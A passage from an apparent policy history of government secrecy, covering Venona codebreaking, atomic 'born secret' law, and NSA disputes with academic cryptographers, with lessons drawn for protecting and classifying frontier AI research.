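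On that evidence, allies who paid for a data centre on American soil would have little leverage over it once it was running. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more leverage, because the project would have to keep buying ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's chips. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to take such resources to a project of their own, although he doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection.

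The allies would also need a commitment that remains in force after the president who made it leaves office. The 1958 agreement rested on a change in the law, and it has lasted far longer than the agreements Roosevelt and Churchill signed in secret. An AI partnership would need similar backing from Congress, with a limit on the Commerce Department's power to suspend it through export controls.

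## Venona: finding spies without revealing how

The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950, which set back Britain's hopes of renewed nuclear cooperation, began with old Soviet telegrams. The US Army had been collecting copies of enciphered Soviet cables since 1939, and on 1 February 1943 its codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia started trying to read them, in a project whose last code name was Venona. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) trace the project to Colonel Carter Clarke, an intelligence officer who wanted to know whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Hitler. Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, began by sorting the cables and stayed on the project for 36 years. Her colleagues could not read any of the cables until after the war, when they found evidence of Soviet spying in America.

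### How a one-time pad works, and how it fails

A Soviet clerk enciphered a telegram in two steps. He first replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. He then added random digits, called the key, from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver held. He added digit by digit without carrying, so 8 plus 4 gave 2. The receiver subtracted the key and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook.

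Suppose the code number is 3825 and the key is 6497. The clerk sends 9212. An eavesdropper cannot work backwards from 9212, because every four-digit message remains possible. The message could be 7129, for example, if the key was 2193. For each of the 10,000 possible messages, exactly one key produces 9212, and if the keys are truly random, all keys are equally likely, so a faster computer would not help.

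The protection fails if another clerk uses the same page.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 3825 | 7129 |
| Key | 6497 | 6497 |
| Enciphered number | 9212 | 3516 |

An eavesdropper who subtracts 3516 from 9212, digit by digit and modulo 10, gets 6706. Subtracting 7129 from 3825 gives the same result, because the key cancels out and leaves only the difference between the two messages. If the eavesdropper guesses that the first message is 3825, perhaps the number for a very common word, the second must be 7129. A single guess proves little, but if guesses along a whole page keep producing common code numbers in both messages, they are probably right. The eavesdropper still has to find out what the numbers mean.

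For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into different pads. (Most histories call the Soviet intelligence service the KGB, though it had other names then.) Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests that pressure from the German advance caused the duplication, though nobody knows for certain. The clerks who used the pads could not have noticed it, because the copies went to different users, often with different page numbers.

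Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first evidence of duplicate pad pages in the autumn of 1943, in cables from Soviet trade officials. A year later Cecil Phillips and others discovered that some of the same pages had been used to encipher a second set of messages, which turned out to be the KGB's. KGB clerks had made this easier by changing how they indicated which page of the pad they had used, because the new method left the page number unenciphered. The change may have been a response to a warning. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) says that Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, apparently told Soviet contacts in 1944 that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code.

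Meredith Gardner, a linguist, then reconstructed the KGB's codebook without ever seeing a copy. On 20 December 1946 he read a two-year-old cable that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

NSA's *Venona Story* counts about 3,000 translated messages, many of them with gaps. The codebreakers could read 49% of the KGB's 1944 cables from New York to Moscow, but only 15% of the 1943 cables and 1.8% of the 1942 cables. Several hundred people in the United States appear in the translations, by name or cover name, as Soviet sources or contacts, and many remain unidentified. The project ended on 1 October 1980. The government released the first translations in July 1995, 52 years after Grabeel began.

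### Evidence that could not go to court

Robert Lamphere, an FBI agent who worked with Gardner from October 1948, matched cover names to people. One cable reported that an agent called SIMA had moved to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington, and the date of the move pointed to Judith Coplon, a young analyst there. The FBI could not show a jury the cable without revealing that the United States had read it. It therefore sent documents through her office as bait, and in March 1949 it arrested her and a Soviet official while she had papers in her purse. Lamphere testified that the suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant". Both of her convictions later failed on appeal.

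Spying that had ended years earlier was harder to prove, because investigators could not catch anyone in the act. Fuchs was identifiable partly because one cable quoted a paper he had written, but a trial became possible only when he confessed to British interrogators. His information led to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold's helped lead to David Greenglass, who confessed in June 1950 and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of this required prosecutors to mention a cable. Theodore Hall, the physicist who had volunteered to the Soviets at 19, did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951. He never stood trial, probably because prosecutors could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking, as Benson and Warner suggest.

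Secrecy was only one obstacle to prosecution. Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, had named dozens of government employees to the FBI in 1945, but those investigations also led to no espionage prosecutions because courts would not accept wiretaps and agents could not catch the suspects passing secrets. The cables would also have been awkward to use in court because they were full of gaps and cover names. Benson (1995), in a classified history written for the NSA, cautioned that a name in the cables did not prove for certain that the person had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. Some of those named were public figures whose loyalty nobody doubted.

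### The spies who knew about Venona

William Weisband, a Russian speaker born in Egypt, had worked for the KGB since the 1930s. He came to Arlington Hall in 1944 without the usual security check, because a colonel who knew him from the Mediterranean vouched for him. Colleagues found him friendly and a little nosy. He sold them jewellery, helped with difficult translations and asked a secretary to show him anything interesting she typed. He was looking over Gardner's shoulder when Gardner worked out the list of atomic scientists.

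Venona eventually led the FBI to Weisband. In 1949 investigators identified an agent in the cables as Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed them to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker in California. York told them in April 1950 that he had met an earlier handler, "Bill", in 1941, and that Bill had proved who he was by producing the missing half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York identified Bill as Weisband.

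The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband in May 1950. He spent a year in prison for contempt after failing to return to a grand jury, but the government never charged him with espionage. The head of the Russian section told Benson that the agency was just as happy with this outcome, since it wanted as little publicity as possible. The agency also told the FBI very little about Weisband's work. The agents on the case did not know about Venona and never interviewed Gardner, so they could not establish what Weisband had seen.

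That gap matters because in 1948 the Soviets replaced or stopped using a series of important cipher systems that the Americans and British had broken or were about to break. Benson has little doubt that Weisband contributed. A US Navy study that October found no clear evidence of a leak. Its writers thought the changes looked like reasonable security measures, but they did not know there was a spy at Arlington Hall.

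Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, learned even more about the translations than Weisband had. He arrived in Washington in October 1949 as the liaison officer of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service and regularly received translations and summaries until he left in June 1951. Arlington Hall had told its British partners about the breakthrough before it told the FBI, and the CIA did not receive any translations until 1953.

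Philby's warnings helped some agents escape. Morris and Lona Cohen, who had worked with the atomic spies, disappeared from the United States and turned up in Britain, where a court convicted them of espionage in 1961. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, after investigators had narrowed their list of suspects to him. Philby had also learned by late September 1949 that the authorities suspected Fuchs, but Fuchs was still in Britain when they arrested him. Moscow had to be careful too, because if every suspect had suddenly fled, investigators would have realized that someone was warning them.

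The KGB could not take back telegrams it had already sent, and from the late 1940s secrecy could no longer hide from Moscow that Arlington Hall was reading them. Benson and Warner still consider the secrecy reasonable in 1950, when the United States was fighting in Korea and war with the Soviet Union was possible. It also kept agents who had not been warned from learning how much the FBI knew. These reasons carry less weight for later decades, when most of the leads were old.

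### Whether anyone told President Truman

President Truman publicly dismissed the charges of Soviet spying against former officials as a "red herring". He may not have known that the cables mention one of the accused, former Assistant Secretary of the Treasury Harry Dexter White, under a cover name.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997, asked the FBI to search its files. The FBI found a memorandum from October 1949, described in the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). Admiral Earl Stone, head of the codebreaking agency, had proposed telling Truman and the director of the CIA about the cables. Clarke, by then a general, "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would tell the President himself if the contents ever required it. According to the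 memorandum, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism*, Bradley also did not want the CIA's director to learn of the messages. Moynihan concluded that nobody ever told Truman about them.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists found evidence to the contrary. In October 1950 the FBI sent its identification of White to the White House through Truman's intelligence adviser, Admiral Sidney Souers, "in a carefully paraphrased form". Michael Warner, the CIA historian who wrote the agency's article, accepts that Venona material reached the White House but has found no sign that it reached Truman, and thinks it probably didn't. Souers met Truman on 4 November, three days after gunmen attacked the house where the President was staying and three days before an election.

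Even if Souers did pass the message on, it might not have changed Truman's mind. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had been sending allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had ignored them. Truman needed to know about the codebreaking to understand why this report deserved more trust than the earlier ones, but Bradley was keeping it secret. A paraphrase that left it out would have looked like another of the same allegations.

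Moynihan's commission used Venona to argue that secrecy had kept the truth from people who needed it, including the public. In the 1950s Americans argued about the guilt of Rosenberg and others without the best evidence, while Senator Joseph McCarthy accused officials on flimsy grounds. Benson and Warner write that many intelligence officers who had no access to Venona took the early spy cases for hysteria, which probably led some to underestimate Soviet espionage.

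The argument for sharing Venona earlier is strongest for the President and the CIA, who could have been told in private. Publishing the cables in 1950 would have confirmed much of what Bentley had said, but it would also have given McCarthy a list of several hundred partly identified people. That danger had largely passed by the 1970s, but the government waited two more decades to publish them.

### Warning an AI lab that it has a spy

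An intelligence agency could face the same choice with an AI lab. Suppose the NSA decrypts a message in which a foreign officer describes a lab's unpublished training method. The NSA could stay silent and let the theft continue, or it could warn the lab. But if the lab then suddenly dismisses a researcher, the foreign service may guess that its messages are being read and change its ciphers.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), describes two ways to pass on such intelligence. The government could give clearances to selected lab staff, who would see more of the evidence but could read it only in secure rooms and share little of it with colleagues. Or it could issue "tearlines", declassified versions that give the warning without the source. Anyone at the lab could act on a tearline, but it has the same weakness as the paraphrase about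 White, since a security chief may well ignore an unexplained warning about a valued researcher. Clearing one or two executives at each lab to see the underlying evidence would make the warning more credible, but would also add a few more people who could leak it.

Unlike the prosecutors of 1950, a lab doesn't need to convince a jury. It can limit a suspect's access to files under cover of a company-wide security review, much as the Allies sent a reconnaissance plane before acting on Ultra. It can also plant a marked document, as the FBI did with Coplon. But an innocent employee could lose their job over evidence they can never see or answer.

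Mitch and colleagues also propose a single federal agency as the labs' point of contact, because companies find the current number of agencies confusing. For intelligence work, they suggest the NSA or the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They want threats to AI labs to rank higher among the priorities that guide American intelligence collection, and clearer legal protection for labs that report attacks. If labs want it, the government could support an industry centre where they warn one another. One person from industry complained that the government sends too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too little analysis of which states are targeting them. The clearinghouse in Trump's order of June 2026 deals with software flaws, so it does not provide that analysis.

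Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre to connect the government with frontier AI companies. Her main concern is people who misuse models, especially to make biological weapons, rather than spies inside labs. She argues that knowledge of how hostile groups seek such abilities is classified, so the companies that build the models cannot use it. She calls the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026 a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up rules as they went, without a shared set of facts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a similar "federal fusion point".

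Such a centre would be most useful in biology, where few incidents are public and, by Hersman's account, no established channel exists. It would also depend on liaison officers, who could themselves be spies, as Philby was. The centre could reduce that risk by giving most members the warnings and only a few the sources, but it would need a written rule on who decides what each lab hears, and someone to review those decisions. In 1949 Bradley took it on himself to decide who would be told about Venona, and the President may never have known that he had.

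## Atomic secrecy law and private research, 1946 to 1979

Atomic energy law extended secrecy beyond the government's own work, such as the Venona codebreaking, to ideas developed privately. From 1946, a physicist working at home, with no government money and no access to secret papers, could create a state secret by having a new idea about atomic bombs. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how this rule arose and includes a history of it by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. The rule is the closest American precedent for treating a private AI lab's algorithmic insights as state secrets.

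### Secret from birth

Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, of December 1945, provided for the free circulation of basic science. It would have let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission restrict technical information, but only within the limits of the Espionage Act. Senators became more cautious after Soviet spying in Canada was exposed early in 1946. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on militarily useful discoveries made by private persons.

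McMahon's committee then gave up trying to separate science from technique and created a new category, Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Everything in the category was secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category almost unchanged and added weapon design. People later called such information "born classified" or "born secret", though the Commission almost never used these terms.

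Unlike atomic secrecy law, ordinary classification treats information as free until an official marks it secret, and officials can generally mark only what the government owns or controls. President Carter's classification order of 1978 barred them from classifying the results of private research that drew on no classified material, unless the government acquired an interest in the work. If an engineer designed a better sonar in her garage, the order gave nobody the power to classify it, although a patent application could still bring a separate secrecy order. If she sketched a new kind of nuclear bomb instead, the sketch was Restricted Data as soon as she drew it. She could be imprisoned for ten years for showing it to a friend if she had reason to believe that it would help a foreign country.

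Congress may not have intended to cover people like her. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had, but suggested adding a few words about the source of the information to remove any doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

### How companies got access

Whether the secrecy law applied to private research hardly mattered at first, because nearly all atomic research took place in government laboratories or under government contracts that imposed the secrecy rules. By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them see Restricted Data in specified fields if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. The Commission gave these companies access permits that covered reactors, except those that drove submarines, but not weapons or the main process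 for enriching uranium.

The permits helped established companies most. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew was out of date. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained that only a favoured few could learn about current reactor problems, and that this group had produced surprisingly few patentable ideas.

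A panel advising Congress had already recommended in 1956 that only weapons information be born secret. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that sensitive reactor work would then fall under the ordinary classification system, which let the military decide for itself what to keep secret. The objection was reasonable, but it did not address the complaint about outsiders.

### The gas centrifuge

In 1960 several American companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas at the centre richer in uranium-235. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so excluding American companies would have left the market to foreign competitors. But centrifuges might let a country make bomb material cheaply in a small plant that was easy to hide.

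The Commission decided to bring centrifuges into the permit system. A company would get government data in return for sharing its own technical results and licensing its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff then noticed that a company that didn't want the government's data would escape the rules, so the final regulation of April 1961 applied whether or not a company wanted the data. As Hewlett points out, the Commission was implying that anyone who did centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

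By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of the private companies, and its staff proposed to stop sharing centrifuge data with the companies. The field closed to them later in the decade. A company that had accepted the rules so it could take part could thus lose its place once the government no longer needed it.

The staff also drafted a new regulation, Part 26, which openly claimed control over information from people who had never taken part in government atomic work. It was revised repeatedly over five years. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, thought Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant to take so drastic a step. New York City's bar association argued in 1967 that Congress had never considered the matter, because private research of military importance hardly existed when it passed the two Acts. The association also considered the regulation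 unconstitutional. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for another opinion, and Part 26 never took effect.

The Commission went back to using no-fund contracts, under which a company received no money but accepted the secrecy rules. The Commission's chief lawyer had objected in 1967 that governments normally govern by issuing orders, not by negotiating with each person. But the contracts had an advantage, because a company that had agreed to secrecy was unlikely to challenge it in court.

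### KMS Fusion

The next private company affected by the rules was KMS Industries of Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its scientific leader, Keith Brueckner, was a physics professor who had advised Los Alamos in the 1950s. Scienceline (2015) reports that in 1968 the Commission asked him to attend a fusion conference organised by the Soviet Union. He came back interested in using lasers to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen. In his computer simulations, a laser vaporised the surface of a small fuel pellet, and the resulting pressure crushed the rest until it released a burst of neutrons.

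The Commission took an interest because hydrogen bombs also work by compressing fusion fuel. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled that the Commission's security officers told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he had to stop. He and KMS's founder, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who let them continue. Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but fair and put the delay at only a few months. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

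KMS set up a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, with about 40 scientists and money from an oil company. It was now competing with government laboratories owned by its regulator. According to Kidder, in *Laser Fusion*, the Livermore laboratory in California had started its own programme in 1962. Brueckner said he had not known about it, but a Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner conceded that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had probably influenced his designs. Because the earlier work was secret, outsiders could not judge who had thought of what. In 1972 Livermore scientists published a paper on laser compression in *Nature* that made points Brueckner had been unable to include in his own papers because they were classified.

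Brueckner applied for a patent on a fuel pellet in July 1970, and a secrecy order followed in October. After the order ended in 1974, the Patent Office refused the application because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon, which nobody may patent. The Energy Department, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's work, sided with Brueckner in court. He won in 1980 and received the patent in 1981, seven years after leaving the company.

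However, secrecy did not cause KMS's failure. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reports that on 13 May 1974 the company announced it had produced what it believed to be fusion neutrons. Mehlhorn writes in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (2024) that KMS promised electricity for the grid within ten years, but its results fell far short of its simulations. Brueckner's early calculations had assumed a perfectly symmetrical implosion and underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand. Livermore had much more money, but its leaders had also been too optimistic, expecting in the early 1960s to get as much energy out as they put in by 1973.

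Outside physicists might have spotted such mistakes sooner if they had seen the work, though nobody can show this. By 1976 KMS was working under federal contract, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Parts of Livermore's research stayed secret until the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to release them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

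### The Progressive case

KMS had reason to cooperate with the government because it needed permission to work, but *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had no such reason. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified papers and worked from published material and conversations with scientists. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

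*The Progressive* sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government went to court, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders that block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Another noted that Congress had not authorised an injunction.

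Warren distinguished Morland's article from the Pentagon Papers on two grounds. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions, and the article contained technical information, whereas the Pentagon Papers were mostly history. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because that took a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys", and compared printing it to revealing troop movements in wartime. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could kill an enormous number of people.

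The magazine argued that Morland's facts were already public. The government answered that combining scattered public facts could create a secret, and that Morland's original thinking could be Restricted Data too. Warren could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources. The magazine also argued that the law was too vague, because citizens could not know which facts the government had released. Kenyon had made much the same complaint about reactors in 1957. Warren rejected the vagueness argument with little explanation.

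The government revealed information by suing. Officials normally refuse to confirm or deny anything published about weapon design, but to persuade the judge, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown declared in a public affidavit that Morland had the basic principles right. Until then, a foreign reader would have had to guess whether the article was correct. Government controls had also failed at Los Alamos, where a student named Dmitri Rotow had found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, in the public library.

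On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers an 18-page letter containing much the same information as Morland's article. On 15 September the government got a court order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* published it. Officials had not known that the paper had a copy. The government dropped both cases on 17 September, after holding back Morland's article for about six months. An appeals court had heard arguments on 13 September but never ruled, and no higher court has decided whether the government may suppress information that is born secret.

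The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that the Act had worked because two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information. When he suggested that the threat of prosecution was more useful to the department than the law itself, its lawyer said that might well be true. The department had also classified a letter in which four government-funded scientists complained to a senator about its handling of the case, and it released the letter only the day before a hearing. In September 1980 the government announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

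### Classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what applying the atomic model to AI would require. Federal agencies would get the power to classify certain kinds of research, including work done outside government, and people who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from terrorists and rival states.

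No existing law allows this. The Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of major economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that a president could not safely rely on an executive order. Even with a new law, they expect the First Amendment's protection of free speech to be the largest obstacle. It covers academic research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. An order against publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Warren's ruling in *The Progressive* would be of little help because it binds no other court. They also note that the destructive power of nuclear weapons was beyond dispute in 1979, while there had not yet been a comparable demonstration of AI's.

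AI models have become much better at hacking since Mark and Scher wrote, which would give the government stronger evidence. It would still have trouble restricting a paper on a cheaper way to train models. Someone would have to apply the method, with enough chips, and then misuse the resulting model, so the damage would not be immediate. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because weights instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people. A law against publishing the weights of a dangerous model would therefore be easier to defend than one against publishing research.

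A secrecy law for AI also faces a practical objection, because AI knowledge is spread across competing companies in several countries and a huge number of published papers, whereas in 1946 the government already held almost all the information it wanted to keep secret. The Commission's director of classification told Congress in 1953 that it was pointless to withhold reactor data once other nations had published the same data. By that standard, a secrecy law would be pointless for much of AI research. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons and that people can share research from a personal computer.

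A law could still cover new methods that only one or two labs know. The labs already keep many of these to themselves for commercial reasons, so the law would mainly affect employees who change jobs, university researchers and small companies. Any of them might discover a classified method independently and have no way of knowing it was secret. The government could publish a list of forbidden methods, but a precise list would tell rivals what to look for.

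No-fund contracts might be a more workable precedent than the born-secret rule. A lab that wanted classified warnings about spies, for example, could agree in return to protect a few named training methods as if they were state secrets. Congress would not have to classify private ideas, and a lab that had consented would have a weaker case in court. The contract would bind only labs that signed it, though, and their consent might not be entirely free. KMS accepted the Commission's terms after security officers had told Brueckner to stop work. The agency that wrote the contracts should also have no AI project of its own, or a lab could, like KMS, have to wait for a competitor's permission to publish.

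## The National Security Agency and university cryptographers, 1975 to 1985

Congress made atomic weapons data secret from the moment it was created, but it never passed a similar law for cryptography, the design and breaking of ciphers. It hardly needed one for most of the Cold War, because the NSA employed most of the leading American experts and governments were almost the only buyers of good ciphers. In the 1970s banks began sending money between computers, and a few university researchers started working on how to protect the transfers. The NSA tried to influence the commercial standard, keep some inventions secret and steer research grants. By 1981 it had settled for asking researchers to show it their papers before publication.

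### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency that later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM designed one. The bureau had few cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. In 1977 it published the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles data in blocks of 64 bits over sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of a key, then looks up the result in eight small tables, called S-boxes, that replace every six bits with four. Everything except the key is public, including the tables.

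An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports, based on declassified documents, that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 48-bit key, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many again. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about half a day. Few organisations other than governments would have paid for one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could find a key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

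In a 1979 speech, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, said the charge that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it was "totally false". The documents about the key show that this was misleading at best. Inman has since explained that the agency wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country with a serious codebreaking effort.

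Critics also suspected the S-boxes, because neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen the numbers. A hidden pattern might have let the agency read messages without trying every key. The explanation came in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker enciphers many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the outputs differ. If some differences turn up more often than chance would predict, they reveal parts of the key. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well, and ciphers with slightly altered S-boxes did much worse.

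Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had built the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked on other ciphers. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, but how much of the work it did is unclear. The designers did not foresee a different attack, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, and the S-boxes had no special protection against it.

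The NSA thus helped protect DES against a clever attacker with a modest computer while making it more vulnerable to a rich one. That makes sense for an agency that both guards American communications and reads foreign ones. But it could not dispel suspicion about the S-boxes without revealing the attack, so for about fifteen years the public could not tell the helpful change from the harmful one.

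### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

With DES, the sender and receiver need the same key, and someone has to deliver it to them safely beforehand. An embassy can manage that, but it is impractical for millions of people who have never met. Diffie and Hellman published a solution in their 1976 paper "New Directions in Cryptography".

A simplified version uses the public numbers 2 and 29. One person secretly picks 5, raises 2 to the fifth power, divides the result by 29 and announces the remainder, 3. The other secretly picks 9, does the same and announces 19. The first person then raises 19 to the fifth power, and the second raises 3 to the ninth. After dividing by 29, both get a remainder of 21, which they can use as their key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 29, 3 and 19 but neither secret. She could find the secrets by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody has published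 a practical way for an ordinary computer to do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, which lets a person publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another secret for reading them. Its security relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. After *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

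GCHQ, the British agency descended from Bletchley Park, had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a key, though he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician new to the agency, found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out the Diffie-Hellman exchange in 1974. GCHQ told the NSA, but neither agency made much use of the idea at first, partly because computers were slow. GCHQ disclosed the work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

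Who had been first therefore stayed secret for more than two decades, but the lead was short. Outsiders caught up with Ellis's idea in about six years, with Cocks's method in under four and with Williamson's in about two. Differential cryptanalysis stayed unpublished for about sixteen years after IBM's team knew of it. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone who thought about computer networks could see the need for a way to agree on keys, whereas very few people outside the agencies were trying to break modern ciphers.

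According to the NSA's internal history, quoted in Stanford Magazine, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. The Atomic Energy Act would have supported that view of a bomb design, but no law supported it for a cipher.

### The letter of July 1977

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University for October 1977. In July, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the society. He pointed out that federal arms trade regulations covered encryption, and claimed that the society and its authors might face prosecution. Until then, export controls had mostly concerned equipment, but Meyer was applying them to scientific articles and talks.

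Meyer wrote the letter on Inman's first day as NSA director. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the agency. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

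Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. In a memo, Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about ciphers had served the Allies well in the Second World War. But businesses had not needed encryption in the 1940s, and he thought weak commercial ciphers had since become a threat to national security too. He had also tried to keep clear of the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which areas to avoid.

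Schwartz found that the two sets of rules on classified information, the President's executive order and the Atomic Energy Act, did not prevent anyone from publishing unclassified work on ciphers. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was a greater risk because a public talk could count as an export if the law was read broadly. He doubted that a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge and concluded that the group could legally publish. Hellman recalled him adding that Stanford would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them.

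This advice came three days before the symposium. Two of the papers were by Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who at first wanted to present them. Schwartz recommended against it, because the university might find it harder to justify paying the students' legal bills and a long court case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. After talking to their families, the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action, but in the 1990s it again turned to export law to control encryption.

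Hellman later became uneasy about his motives. He still thought he had been right to publish most of what he did, but he remembered deciding to publish largely because the fight would make him influential. Steven Aftergood, the secrecy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, makes the general point that researchers with a breakthrough have a personal stake when they judge whether it is safe to publish.

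### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to impose a secrecy order whenever the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The office could not lift the order by itself.

In the spring of 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, not to reveal the principles of his encryption device to anyone but federal agents. The university had applied for a patent on the device about six months earlier. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The Patent Office gave no reasons, no end date and no information about how to appeal. Carl Nicolai's group of engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler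 they planned to sell. Both cases made the newspapers. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the scrambler order in October.

Most inventors got less attention. The House Committee on Government Operations counted between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders in force during most of the 1960s and 1970s. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. The Act promised compensation, but inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. Some orders also stayed in force after the invention was declassified. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, partly to avoid the expense of burning 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, but the order on its patent application remained until 1975.

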